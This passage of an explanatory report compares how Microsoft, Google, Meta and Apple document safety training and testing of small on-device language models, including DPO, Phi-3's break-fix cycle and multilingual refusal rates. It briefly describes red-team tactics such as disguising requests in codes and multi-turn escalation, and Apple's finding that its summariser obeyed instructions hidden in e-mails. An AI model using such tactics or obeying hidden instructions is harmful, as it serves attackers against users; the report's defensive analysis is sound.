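# How Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple document the safety of their small and on-device language models

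## The five model families and the parts of a safety process

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word or piece of a word (a token) should come next. It makes each prediction using a large set of numbers, called parameters, that are adjusted during training. The largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more and run in data centres. A small language model has roughly 1 to 15 billion, few enough to run on a laptop or, at the lower end, a phone. An on-device model runs on the user's own phone or computer instead of a server. People use such models to summarise mail, rewrite notes or take dictation, often without a network connection.

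Microsoft, Google, Meta and Apple have all published something about how they made their small models safe. In these accounts, safety mostly means that the model does not produce content its developer's policy forbids. The Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists five kinds of such content for Google's Gemma models: material that sexually exploits children, dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide, sexually explicit content, hate speech, and harassment. The opposite fault, declining a harmless request, is called over-refusal, and it tends to become more common when a developer trains a model hard against harmful answers.

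### The families

| Family | Developer | First release | Later versions | Parameters | Where it runs | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | Microsoft | Phi-3, April 2024 | Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, March 2026 | Phi-3: 3.8B, 7B, 14B; newest: 15B | Phones (3.8B), laptops, servers; Phi Silica inside Windows | Yes, except Phi Silica |
| Gemma | Google DeepMind | February 2024 | Gemma 4, 2026 | E2B: 2.3B effective; E4B: 4.5B effective; also 12B, 26B, 31B | Phones (E2B, E4B), laptops, workstations | Yes |
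| Llama 3.2 (text models) | Meta | September 2024 | Llama 4, April 2025, with no phone-sized model | 1B, 3B | Phones, laptops | Yes, under Meta's own licence |
| Gemini Nano | Google | December 2023 | Several updates, among them nano-v3 (August 2025) | 1.8B and 3.25B at launch | Android phones | No |
| Apple's on-device models | Apple | 2024 | AFM 3 Core and AFM 3 Core Advanced, June 2026 | About 3B; Core Advanced: 20B stored, 1 to 4B active | iPhones, iPads, Macs | No |

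According to Microsoft's *One year of Phi*, Phi-3 was the first Phi model that Microsoft offered to customers. It is also the one Phi model with a paper devoted to its safety, Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes the newest Phi model. Microsoft is, however, moving away from Phi in its own products. Al-Joundi (2026), in *Microsoft Aion Instruct*, set out a plan to replace Phi Silica, the 3.8-billion-parameter model in Windows, with the 2.3-billion-parameter Aion Instruct, with general release targeted for late January 2027. The Edge browser has already switched from Phi-4-mini to Aion Instruct, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Microsoft Ships Aion Instruct, a 2.3B Open Model*. Microsoft has also released Aion Instruct's weights under the permissive MIT licence.

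The parameter counts in the table are not quite comparable. According to Google DeepMind's model card, the "E" in E2B stands for "effective". The model has 5.1 billion parameters in total, but more than half of them are in lookup tables, which are quick to access and need little arithmetic. Apple's larger model is even harder to classify as small. Apple says it has 20 billion parameters, which stay in the phone's flash storage, and that the system loads a selection of 1 to 4 billion of them into working memory depending on the request.

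### From training text to a phone

In pre-training, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters until it predicts the next token well. Gemma 4's pre-training data included web documents in more than 140 languages, along with code, images and audio. A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training, which covers everything done after pre-training, teaches it to answer questions and follow instructions, and most safety training happens at this stage. Google publishes both the pre-trained and post-trained versions of Gemma 4, so anyone can download a version whose training data Google filtered but which Google did not tune to its content policies.

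Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest form of post-training. Developers pair prompts with the answers they want, such as a request for a phishing e-mail with a short refusal, and train the model to reproduce the answers. Many then add direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Google used it to make the first Gemini Nano models from larger Gemini models.

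Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. In the *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, the weights of E2B take 4.6 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit form and 0.8 in the phone version, which uses a mixture of 2-bit and 4-bit numbers. Google and Apple both apply the rounding during training so that the model adapts to it. Quantization can still weaken some abilities more than others. The Decoder's *Bonsai 27B is a full open reasoning model* reports that when the start-up PrismML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to about one bit per weight, the company's own tests showed almost no loss in mathematics and coding but larger losses in following instructions and using tools. That compression is far harsher than Google's, but the result is a reason not to infer from a good mathematics score that quantization left a model's refusals unchanged.

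An adapter is a small set of parameters added to a model to specialise it for one task, such as summarising. Each adapter is made for a particular model, so Al-Joundi warns Windows developers that apps with custom adapters for Phi Silica will need work before they run on Aion Instruct.

The remaining terms concern testing and release. Red teaming means trying to make a model misbehave. Microsoft's testers, for example, disguised harmful requests in simple codes, or got Phi-3 to say "yes" to a string of prompts before asking for something harmful. A guard model is a separate classifier that checks a model's inputs or outputs; Apple uses guardrail models specific to each language. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters, run them and change them, as with Gemma 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence.

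### The usual order of a safety process

Microsoft's Phi-3 paper sets out a cycle of five stages, which starts with the safety data and ends with a list of weaknesses. Google and Apple describe steps that come before and after these. Put together, they give roughly this order:

1. Data filtering. The developer removes harmful or private material before training. Google filtered Gemma 4's data for child sexual abuse material at several points, took out certain personal information, and removed unsafe or toxic examples from the post-training data as well.
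2. Safety training. The developer mixes safety examples into fine-tuning. For Phi-3, Microsoft took public datasets, regenerated some of the answers with GPT-4, and wrote further examples against weaknesses that its red team had found.
3. Automated evaluation. The model answers large sets of test prompts, and often another model grades it. Microsoft had GPT-4 simulate hostile users in conversation with Phi-3 and score the replies, then used results of this kind to choose which versions to pass on to human testers.
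4. Red teaming. People attack the chosen versions, with software to help them. Microsoft's red team worked independently of the group that did the safety training.
5. Release decision. Someone weighs the results and picks a version, or holds it back. The Gemma Team's stated test is that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks, and it attaches no number to that.
6. Filters in the product. Guard models, blocklists and similar checks run alongside the model once people are using it.

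In practice, the safety process returns to earlier steps. Microsoft calls its version a "break-fix" cycle because it uses the red team's findings to revise the training data. The company repeated this cycle several times before release.

Somebody else often handles the sixth stage, too. Apple controls the phone, the operating system and the model, and can attach a filter to all three. Google can only advise the people who download Gemma, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* leaves them to choose safeguards that suit their product. The Gemma Team ran its safety tests without filters, which is the right condition for a model that many people will run without any. For a closed product such as Apple's, a test with filters is closer to what the user gets, because a test without them measures only the model.

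### What small size changes

A smaller model has less capacity, as developers' own figures show. On MMLU Pro, a set of hard exam questions, Gemma 4 E2B scores 60.0 per cent and the 31-billion-parameter version scores 85.2. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, they score 38 and 76. The second gap probably matters more for safety, because an app maker who writes "do not give medical advice" into a model's standing instructions relies on the model to obey. Low capacity can also make a model safer, since a model that knows less chemistry can reveal less about dangerous chemistry. Google reports minimal policy violations at every size of Gemma 4, so its published results do not suggest that the smaller models are less safe.

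Memory is the tighter limit on a phone. By PrismML's account, again in The Decoder, an iPhone with 12 gigabytes of memory lets a single app use only about 6, and the model has to share that with its cache, the stored intermediate results for the conversation so far. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give the size of this cache, at 16-bit precision and for one conversation, as

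cache in bytes = 2 × L × h × d × n × 2

where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (the parts of each layer that store past tokens), d the size of each head and n the number of tokens in the conversation. The first 2 is there because the model stores two sets of numbers per token, and the last because each number takes two bytes. For Llama 3 8B, an older and larger relative of the Llama 3.2 models, the formula gives about half a gigabyte at 4,000 tokens and 17 gigabytes at 128,000. Newer designs shrink the cache sharply: E2B needs only 0.05 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens.

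Some phones seem to have room for a guard model, though it is common to conclude otherwise. The quantized E4B takes 2.3 gigabytes, so a second small model would fit on the 12-gigabyte iPhone, but it might well not fit on a phone with half the memory. Memory is the main constraint, because the phone's other software needs it too. Speed is less of an obstacle, because a guard model mainly processes text, which is much faster than generating it. Google's *Gemma 4* page for developers gives E2B's speed on the graphics chip of a recent Samsung phone as 3,808 tokens a second for processing a prompt and 52 for generating an answer. At those speeds, a 500-token answer would take nearly ten seconds to generate, and a guard model of the same size could process it in about an eighth of a second.

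A company that hosts a chatbot on a server can log conversations, block a new kind of attack the day it appears, or pass a difficult question to a stronger model. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026), an audit of the Apple model that outside developers can use, points out that on-device models typically run without any of this: "the model's output is what the user sees." The audit is more about confident factual errors and needless refusals than forbidden content, but the lack of a server matters for both, because any check has to run on the device.

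Developers cannot recall open weights once they have released them. If testers find a serious flaw in Phi-3 or Llama 3.2, the developer can publish a better version and take down the old one, but copies already on other people's machines stay as they are, and their owners may retrain them, including to make them refuse less. With a closed on-device model, the developer can replace the copies already in use. Microsoft expects most Windows apps to move from Phi Silica to Aion Instruct with no action from the people who wrote them. Replacing a model can also make old safety tests obsolete. Al-Joundi tells developers to check apps that rely on Phi Silica's particular behaviour, because the new model's answers are different.

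### The documents

Most of the evidence about these models comes from the companies that built them, and it comes in documents of very different weight.

A technical report describes how a developer built and tested a model, usually at the length of a research paper. Microsoft published a separate safety paper for Phi-3, with tables of scores for each model and for competitors, whereas the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* has one section on safety and gives the results in words. A model card is a shorter summary that comes with the download and covers intended uses, limitations and known risks. A company post announces a product and may contain very little about safety. Apple's post of June 2026 covers its safety methods in one sentence, listing multilingual training, guardrail models and red teaming refined by native speakers. The post promises a technical report later that summer, and Al-Joundi's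 post on Aion Instruct also promises a report. Developer documentation tells programmers how to use a model. It rarely includes an argument that the model is safe, but it can be the best source for details of what ships, such as file sizes, default settings and which filters a programmer can change.

Companies can publish these documents without outside review, and the documents are not independent of one another. Google's model card for Gemma 4 reports "major improvements" in content safety in almost the same words as the technical report, and neither gives a figure, so together they are only one piece of evidence. Outside audits, such as the one by Pandey and colleagues, are an independent source, although theirs is still a preprint under review and they could reach Apple's model only through Apple's developer interface.

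## Safety post-training: what each developer trained into its small models

Safety post-training changes a model's parameters so that it responds differently to harmful requests, and copies of the model keep the change. Filtering the pre-training text happens earlier and limits what the model learns. A model that was not trained on instructions for making a poison cannot easily repeat them, but it has not learned to decline the request either, and may make up an answer. A filter in the product is separate from the model, so if someone removes it, the user sees the model's unfiltered output.

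A developer that filters its pre-training text lightly has more to do in post-training. Apple deliberately filtered lightly for its first on-device and server models, which Gunter, Wang and colleagues describe in *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2024). Apple removed sexual material, profanity, spam and personal data but avoided "overly aggressive filtering", because its features would have to handle unpleasant content. For example, an app that summarises messages may have to summarise a threatening one. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* does not indicate how strictly Google filtered its pre-training text.

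### How direct preference optimization works

Unlike SFT, DPO also trains on an answer to avoid. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. The log-ratio, ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less likely. The developer chooses β, a positive number that is often 0.1. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any real number to a value between 0 and 1.

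For example, a prompt might ask for a phishing e-mail, with a short refusal as the preferred answer and the e-mail as the rejected one. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5, or 0.693. After some training, the refusal's log-ratio has risen by 2, making the refusal about seven times as likely as before, and the e-mail's log-ratio has fallen by 3, making the e-mail about a twentieth as likely. The difference between the log-ratios is now 5, which becomes 0.5 when multiplied by a β of 0.1. Since σ(0.5) is 0.622, the loss has dropped to 0.474.

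The formula comes from an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the main model then practises writing answers that the reward model scores highly. Apple gives the usual objective in its 2024 report: make the following as large as possible,

average reward r(x,y) − β × (divergence of π from π_ref)

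where the divergence measures how far the model's answers have drifted from the reference model's. For a fixed reward, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β). Turned round, this means that the reward equals β times the answer's log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Reward models usually assume that the probability of a person preferring one answer is σ of the difference between the two rewards. Put the log-ratios into that expression and the prompt term cancels. What remains, after taking minus the logarithm, is the DPO loss.

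DPO doesn't need a reward model, and β has the same role in both methods. A large β keeps the model near its starting point. With β at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the movement in the phishing example would have reduced the loss to 0.079, and moving further could lower it only slightly more.

A falling loss does not prove that the model now refuses, because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the refusal's log-ratio were −1 and the e-mail's −6, the loss would again be 0.474, even though the refusal had become less likely than at the start. The lost probability would have gone to answers that nobody had compared. This is one reason developers have to test what a model writes after safety training.

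The formula favours whichever answer the developer marked as preferred, and nothing in it refers to harm. If the preferred answer in every safety pair is a refusal, the model may learn to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. The obvious remedy is to add pairs for harmless requests in which the helpful answer is preferred to the refusal.

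### Deciding what counts as harmful

Annotators need a policy before they can mark one answer as better than another. Apple uses a safety taxonomy, a list of sensitive kinds of content. In 2024 the taxonomy had 12 main categories and 51 subcategories, including illegal activities, graphic violence and adult sexual material. The technical report on the next generation of models (Apple, 2025) lists 6 categories and 58 subcategories, so Apple had evidently regrouped the list and expanded it slightly. Apple's June 2026 post mentions the taxonomy but doesn't give its size.

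Apple's list is longer than the five kinds of content that Google lists for Gemma, but comparing their lengths is not very informative because Apple does not forbid everything on its list. Apple sets a separate policy for each feature. A tool that works on the user's own text can be fairly permissive, while a feature that might produce content nobody asked for needs tighter limits. Every policy prohibits illegal content and requires special care with self-harm. Apple therefore trained only a baseline of safe behaviour into the shared model and left the rest to the adapters for individual features.

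Apple reported in 2024 that over 10 per cent of its training data was adversarial or related to safety or sensitive topics. The figure appears in Apple's account of post-training, so it presumably excludes the trillions of tokens of web text. The category is broad, covering calm questions about sensitive subjects as well as attempts to trick the model, and Apple gives one figure for its on-device and server models together. Even so, other developers could compare it with their own share. Google gives no such figure for Gemma 4.

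To create the data, annotators labelled conversations by safety category, chose between pairs of answers and rewrote bad ones. Apple used some of this material directly and some as a starting point for synthetic examples. Annotators also graded individual answers for harmlessness, separately from truthfulness and instruction-following, and Apple used these grades in training its reward model. Separate grades are especially useful for refusals, because a curt refusal of a reasonable request can score well on harmlessness and badly on instruction-following, while a single overall preference would combine the two.

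In describing Gemma 4's safety data, Google mostly explains what it removed. Taking toxic answers out of the fine-tuning data prevents the model from imitating them but does not teach it how to respond to toxic requests. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* mentions training examples that contain refusals, but Google used these to stop the model from making things up, and credits them with better scores for factual accuracy. For harmful requests, the report mentions "train-time mitigations" that align the model with Google's policies. These could be example refusals, rewards during reinforcement learning or something else.

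### The recipes

Google trained the first Gemma models with SFT followed by RLHF, and has kept to a broadly similar approach since. *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), which uses Gemma 2 in its experiments, summarises Gemma 2's post-training as SFT, RLHF and model merging. Merging means averaging the parameters of several copies of a model trained with different settings. Google also used distillation for the smaller Gemma 2 models, and for Gemma 3 it combined distillation from a larger model with reinforcement learning.

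The Gemma 4 technical report describes the post-training approach as "similar" to Gemma 3's. The significant difference is a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This similarity makes it harder to interpret the large safety improvements that Google reports over Gemma 3, which might come from better data, a better teacher model or the thinking mode itself. Without knowing which, a developer who switches the thinking mode off to save time cannot tell whether doing so makes the model less safe.

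Meta made the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3.2 from its larger Llama 3.1 models by pruning, which removes parameters from a trained network, and by distillation. It then trained them with SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. In rejection sampling, a model generates several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes on the best ones. These are general methods for training a helpful assistant, and they can also teach safety. How much safety they taught these models depends on how many of the prompts were harmful or borderline, which can't be determined from a list of methods.

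Apple's 2024 recipe combined nearly all of these techniques. After SFT, Apple trained a set of models by rejection sampling, DPO and reinforcement learning, and called the best of them a "model committee". People compared the committee's answers, Apple updated the reward model with their choices, and the next round began with a new committee. In Apple's own reinforcement learning algorithm, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training reinforces an answer according to how far its reward exceeds the average of the others. On a harmful prompt, training reinforces a polite refusal only if the reward model scores it above the attempts to comply, so much of the safety training depends on the reward model's judgement.

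Apple treated safety as one of many post-training tasks and measured it alongside the others during development, rather than adding it as a final stage. This is a sensible way to limit over-refusal, since a separate final stage could make the model more cautious after the tests of helpfulness were over. To find the right mixture of SFT data, Apple slightly raised or lowered the share of one component, trained a model on the new mixture and looked at the change in benchmark scores. The same experiment would show how much a given increase in safety data reduces helpfulness. Apple has not published such results, so outsiders know the 10 per cent figure but not how the model would have behaved with 5 or 20 per cent.

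By 2025, Apple's emphasis had moved away from safety. It lists four groups of prompts for reinforcement learning, none specifically about safety: text prompts in several languages, prompts with images, mathematics, and scientific questions about images. A reward model scored the answers to the text prompts and the general image prompts, and Apple says this part of the training aimed at general preferences such as helpfulness and following instructions. Safety could still have entered through the reward model, because Apple again trained it on grades of individual answers, which had included harmlessness grades the year before.

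One part of Apple's 2025 recipe might weaken training on borderline requests. Apple found that its graders disagreed on about 20 to 30 per cent of the preference data, usually where prompts were subjective, difficult or obscure. It then built a selection method that favours prompts on which the different judgements agree, which raised scores on several benchmarks by 4 to 10 per cent. But reasonable graders are likely to disagree about requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless. If the pool contained such requests, the method would tend to leave them out, and the model would learn less about them from reinforcement learning.

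Apple's 2025 safety work put more weight on languages. The company first aligned the shared model for safety across languages, then added safety data to the adapters for particular features, along with datasets on culture-specific risks and stereotypes. Across post-training as a whole, Apple still sampled English and other languages in a ratio of 80 to 20, in both SFT and RLHF. The models supported 16 languages, so an even split among the other 15 would have given each about 1.3 per cent of the data. The ratio for the safety data alone may have been different, but if it was similar, a refusal in Turkish or Danish depended largely on what the model had learned in English.

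Apple says its 2026 models all shared an initial foundation before they specialised, and that post-training combined SFT with several stages of reinforcement learning. The process still includes multilingual safety alignment, but Apple does not state what share of the training data is for safety. *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (Simon, 2026), an outside investigation of the larger on-device model published on 25 October, summarises in three sentences what Apple had said about that model by then.

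### Whether the small model got its own safety training

A developer can describe excellent safety training for a family of models without making clear what the smallest model learned. The published accounts differ more in how clearly they explain this than in anything else about their training recipes.

| Small model | Safety-related training described for it in particular | What it shares with larger models |
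|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | Microsoft's safety data and repeated rounds of tuning | Little; the whole family is small |
| Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | SFT, rejection sampling and DPO on the small models, as general post-training | Llama 3.1 as the source for pruning and distillation |
| Apple on-device, 2024 | Adapter data against instructions hidden in text | The safety share of the post-training data |
| Apple on-device, 2025 and 2026 | No separate account; safety data in feature adapters (2025) | Multilingual safety alignment |
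| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | No separate account | One description for all five sizes |
| Gemini Nano | No separate account | Distillation from larger Gemini models |

A student model distilled from a teacher that has only been pre-trained has few refusals to copy, because the teacher has had no safety training. Apple distilled its first on-device model this way. It pruned a 6.4-billion-parameter model to get a starting point, then trained the smaller model to predict the next token, with 90 per cent of the weight on a teacher model's prediction and 10 per cent on the token that actually came next. This raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark, by about 5 per cent, but it would have had almost no effect on refusals, because the text being predicted was ordinary pre-training data.

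In 2025 Apple used a different teacher for about the last tenth of the on-device model's main pre-training run, again before any safety training. Meta also distilled Llama 3.2 before SFT and DPO. The safe behaviour of all these models therefore had to come mainly from post-training on the small model.

Distillation after safety training can transfer refusals if the student's training data includes the teacher's refusals. In 2024 Apple trained its on-device model on more than a million answers written by a committee of teacher models. Apple found that small models gained a great deal from more prompts, whereas for larger models the quality of the data mattered much more than the quantity. This suggests that safety training for a small model should cover a wide range of requests. The student has to generalize from examples, such as a refusal to write a phishing e-mail, to other requests of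 the same kind. With few examples, it may learn the wording of a refusal but not which requests to refuse. This is an inference from how distillation works, as Apple did not publish a comparison of the committee's refusals with the student's.

Apple reported one case in which a larger and a smaller model behaved differently after similar post-training. When asked to summarise a text that contained a question or an instruction, the on-device model tended to answer the question or follow the instruction, while the server model did not. This is a safety problem because an attacker can hide instructions in an e-mail that a phone will summarise. Apple collected many such texts, had the server model summarise them, and added the summaries to the training data for the on-device model's summarisation adapter.

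The case concerns a single behaviour, and Apple gives no failure rates for it, but it suggests that safe behaviour in a large model is not good evidence of the same behaviour in a smaller model from the same family, even when both have had the same kind of post-training. It also suggests that a developer who looks for the gap can try to close it with examples from the larger model. Apple made the repair in the adapter, so an app that used the shared model without that adapter would not have benefited.

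Google's account of Gemma 4 would be stronger if it included something similar. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training once, for all five sizes. Google claims low violation rates at every size but gives no figures, so readers cannot tell whether E2B does as well as the 31-billion-parameter model. Low rates at every size would be a fair answer to the worry about small models, and arguably a better one than a description of special training, because the outcome matters more than the method. Google DeepMind's model card gives no figures for needless refusals either, describing them only as low.

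Of these models, Gemini Nano has the least documented safety training. Google says it distilled Nano from larger Gemini models, but does not appear to have described any safety tuning of Nano itself. Nano could have inherited much of the larger models' safety behavior if they had already been safety-trained and the distillation data included harmful requests. If distillation took place only in pre-training, any refusals would have had to come from later work that Google has not described.

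Gemini may similarly have influenced when Apple's newest on-device models refuse. At a press event in June 2026, Apple's AI vice-president Amar Subramanya said that both models were "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). He also said that Apple trained them on proprietary data with reinforcement learning. If the Gemini outputs included answers to harmful or borderline prompts, some of Google's judgement about when to refuse may have passed into Apple's models. Apple's own safety training would then have had to correct any answers that did not fit its policies. If the outputs covered only tasks such as writing and reasoning, Google's influence on refusals was probably small.

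## Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3 and its successors

Phi-3 has the most detailed published account of safety training among these models. That account, *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, covers only small models: Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Phi-3-small (7 billion) and Phi-3-medium (14 billion). Microsoft's main claim is that repeated rounds of testing and retraining removed many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning typically can. Its evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the finished models were much safer than the same models without safety training.

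### The five stages

Microsoft starts each round by preparing data. It used GPT-4 to regenerate some of the answers in public datasets, including the preference data from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* by Bai and colleagues (2022) and the BeaverTails set by Ji and colleagues (2023). It also reworded questions as instructions, using a method from *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi and colleagues (2024). This is useful because a model that declines to answer "How would someone do this?" may still obey "Write a guide to this". Microsoft also added the datasets built from red-team findings.

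The second stage is SFT and DPO. Microsoft mixed safety examples with general ones in both, probably because a period of training only on refusals would make a model worse at other tasks. Microsoft could turn a red-team finding into example answers for SFT or preference pairs for DPO, whichever worked better. It does not give the share of safety data for Phi-3, so readers cannot compare it with the 10 per cent or more that Apple reported.

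In the third stage, Microsoft trained several versions of the model on different selections of data and measured the safety and general quality of each. It could return to training before the red team tested any of them. This smaller, faster loop within the cycle relied mostly on automated scores. On the main automated test, which used simulated conversations with GPT-4, Microsoft judged its final models comparable to or better than Mistral, Gemma and Llama 3 models of similar size.

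Microsoft used GPT-4 to help write the training answers, to attack the model and to grade its responses. If GPT-4 misclassified some kind of harmful answer as acceptable, it could have put such answers into the training data and then passed them in the test. Repeating the automated loop would not reveal this error, which is a good reason to have people test the model too.

The independent AI Red Team tested the models in the fourth stage. It took its harm categories from Microsoft's company-wide standard for responsible AI. These categories did not always match those in the training data, so the testers could find harms that the data had missed. Their tests covered phishing and cybersecurity, current events, bias, hate speech, sexual content and violence, all in English.

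The testers used four scenarios, in which two kinds of adversary each used either a single prompt or a conversation of several turns. A low-skilled adversary is an ordinary user who asks for harmful content directly, while an intermediate adversary tries to get round the safety training. Software generated many of the prompts and scored the replies, and the testers checked the scores by hand.

None of the red team's scenarios involved an expert attacker, which is a significant gap for a model with open weights. An expert can run thousands of automated attempts on a private machine or retrain the model to comply with harmful requests. The red team also ran the same tests on Gemma 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a Llama 3 model. Microsoft did not publish the results, so readers cannot tell whether Phi-3 resisted attacks better than those models did.

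In the last stage, Microsoft combined the red team's findings with the automated scores and identified the weaknesses that the next round of training should address.

### One weakness, followed through a round

Suppose testers find that a release candidate refuses a direct request for a fake news report about closed polling stations, but writes the report on the sixth turn of a conversation. The automated tests missed this because none of their simulated conversations were about elections. The team first has to work out how general the weakness is. If the model will also write a fake report that a hospital has closed, the weakness extends to false public announcements in general, and training data about elections would fix only part of it.

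Someone then writes a few hundred conversations that end in requests of this kind. For SFT, each conversation needs a good final answer, perhaps a brief refusal with an offer to help write an accurate notice. For DPO, it also needs a rejected answer, which can be the fake report the model wrote for the testers. To limit over-refusal, the team should add some requests for genuine notices, such as one telling voters that a polling station has moved, and mark the helpful answer as preferred.

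The team trains three versions. The first, trained on only a little of the new data, still writes the fake report in a third of the test conversations. The second, trained on much more, almost never writes it but also refuses to write genuine notices. The third is also trained on genuine notices and does well on both counts, so it goes to the red team. The testers' original conversations no longer produce the fake report, but new ones get the model to write a false announcement from a bank. The team adds this to the list for the next round.

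The new attempts matter most in this example, since the original conversations may stop working only because the model has learned from very similar ones.

### The 75 per cent reduction

Microsoft measured the effect of the whole cycle by testing the Phi-3 models before and after several rounds, using prompts from the AI Red Team's earlier work. Harmful responses fell by 75 per cent on average across several categories of harm. Microsoft warns that the models gave harmful responses more often in these tests than they would in normal use, because the testers wrote the prompts to provoke them.

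A relative reduction does not show how often the model still fails. Falls from 40 to 10 per cent and from 4 to 1 per cent are both reductions of 75 per cent. If each attempt is independent, ten hostile prompts have a 65 per cent chance of producing at least one harmful answer from a model that fails 10 per cent of the time, and just under a 10 per cent chance from one that fails 1 per cent of the time. Microsoft charts the percentages for each category, which are more informative than the average.

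Microsoft does not explain whether its average is the mean of the reductions in each category or the reduction across all prompts. Suppose harmful responses fall from 40 to 4 per cent in one category and from 10 to 4 per cent in another. The reductions are 90 and 60 per cent, which average 75 per cent. But if both categories have the same number of prompts, harmful responses overall fall from 25 to 4 per cent, a reduction of 84 per cent.

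Microsoft also does not say whether it kept the test prompts out of the training data. It built that data from the red team's findings and then tested the models on prompts the red team had used. If the training data contained some of these prompts, or close variants, part of the improvement may be memorisation. Using these prompts could also have made the improvement look smaller, since testers' prompts are harder than most of what ordinary users type. A new set of prompts, written by people who had not seen the training data, would have given a more reliable result.

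The starting models had no safety alignment, so almost any competent safety training should have produced a large improvement. Suppose harmful responses fell from 40 per cent to 13 per cent after the first round and to 10 per cent by the end. The total reduction would be 75 per cent, but the later rounds would account for only 3 of the 30 percentage points. If the first round had lowered the rate only to 30 per cent, the later rounds would account for 20 points. Microsoft published no figures for the rounds in between, so its result is consistent with either case.

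Even a steady fall from round to round would not show that repetition was the cause, because each round also added data. Microsoft could have separated the two effects by training the original model on the safety data from all rounds at once, but it reports no such experiment. If that model had done as well as the one trained in rounds, the data would explain the improvement.

However, Microsoft could not have started with the final dataset, because the later data existed only after testers had attacked earlier versions of the model. Repetition may help a developer find out what the data should contain, even if it adds nothing as a training method, and this seems the most plausible reading of the result. If so, the developer can also reuse the accumulated data to start its next small model from a better position, as Microsoft later did with Phi-4-mini.

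The three models still behaved differently after the break-fix cycle. On a public test of refusals, Phi-3-small refused 96.5 per cent of the harmful prompts, while Phi-3-mini refused only 75 per cent.

### Phi-3.5 in other languages

In August 2024 Microsoft announced Phi-3.5-mini, which again has 3.8 billion parameters, and the much larger Phi-3.5-MoE. MoE stands for "mixture of experts", a design that divides a model into many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Both models handle several languages, and it was unclear whether safety training would work as well in other languages as in English.

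The AI Red Team tested Phi-3.5-MoE by hand in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English, with fluent speakers of each. It used the same prompts, translated into each language, and the model behaved similarly in all four. The model typically refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted well-known single-prompt attacks. It refused slightly more often in English, but the testers saw no significant difference in the harmful content it produced.

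One multi-turn strategy worked in all four languages and got the model to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech. The testers also adapted it to Dutch and Chinese cultural settings, but the model produced similar content when they tried those settings in English. The weakness was therefore general, and better translation would not have removed it. Microsoft reports no fix for it in Phi-3.5, though another round might have addressed it.

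The model often refused in English when the request was in another language. These refusals still withhold the harmful content, but a user who reads no English may not understand them. They also suggest that the model learned to refuse mainly from English examples. Microsoft warns that safety training in English may transfer less well to languages with less training text, and the red team did not test those languages extensively.

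For Phi-3.5-mini, the model small enough to run on a phone, Microsoft reports automated tests in these languages. One used XSafety, a dataset with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, with GPT-4 classifying each reply as a refusal or not. Another used GPT-4 to simulate conversations with requests for harmful content and to grade the replies from 0 to 7 for severity.

| Language | Malicious prompts refused (XSafety) | Replies with a severity of 3 or more (simulated conversations) |
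|---|---|---|
| German | 88.1% | 0.7% |
| French | 87.4% | 1.0% |
| Spanish | 86.4% | 1.6% |
| Chinese | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| Japanese | 60.0% | 1.0% |

Phi-3.5-mini did not refuse about 1,100 of the malicious Japanese prompts. Many of those replies may have been harmless, because a model can correct a hateful assumption or give safe advice without refusing. The simulated conversations also suggest this, since Japanese did no worse than French in them. Still, the difference in refusals is large enough that someone should have read the Japanese replies. The red team tested four languages by hand, and Japanese was not one of them. The larger model refused 71.4 per cent of the Japanese prompts, 11 points more than the mini. In the other four languages, the two models were within about three points of each other.

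Microsoft also asked both models to rate the toxicity of about 1,000 prompts per language and compared their ratings with those of human reviewers. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. Across seven languages, Phi-3.5-mini scored between 0.16 and 0.21 and Phi-3.5-MoE between 0.25 and 0.38. Both ranges show weak agreement, and an app maker should not rely on Phi-3.5-mini to moderate comments in these languages.

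### What the Phi-4 models kept, dropped and added

Later Phi models kept most of the Phi-3 approach to data and automated testing. Human red teaming is prominent in Microsoft's accounts up to March 2025 but much less so afterward.

| Model | Safety data | Human red teaming | What Microsoft reports |
|---|---|---|---|
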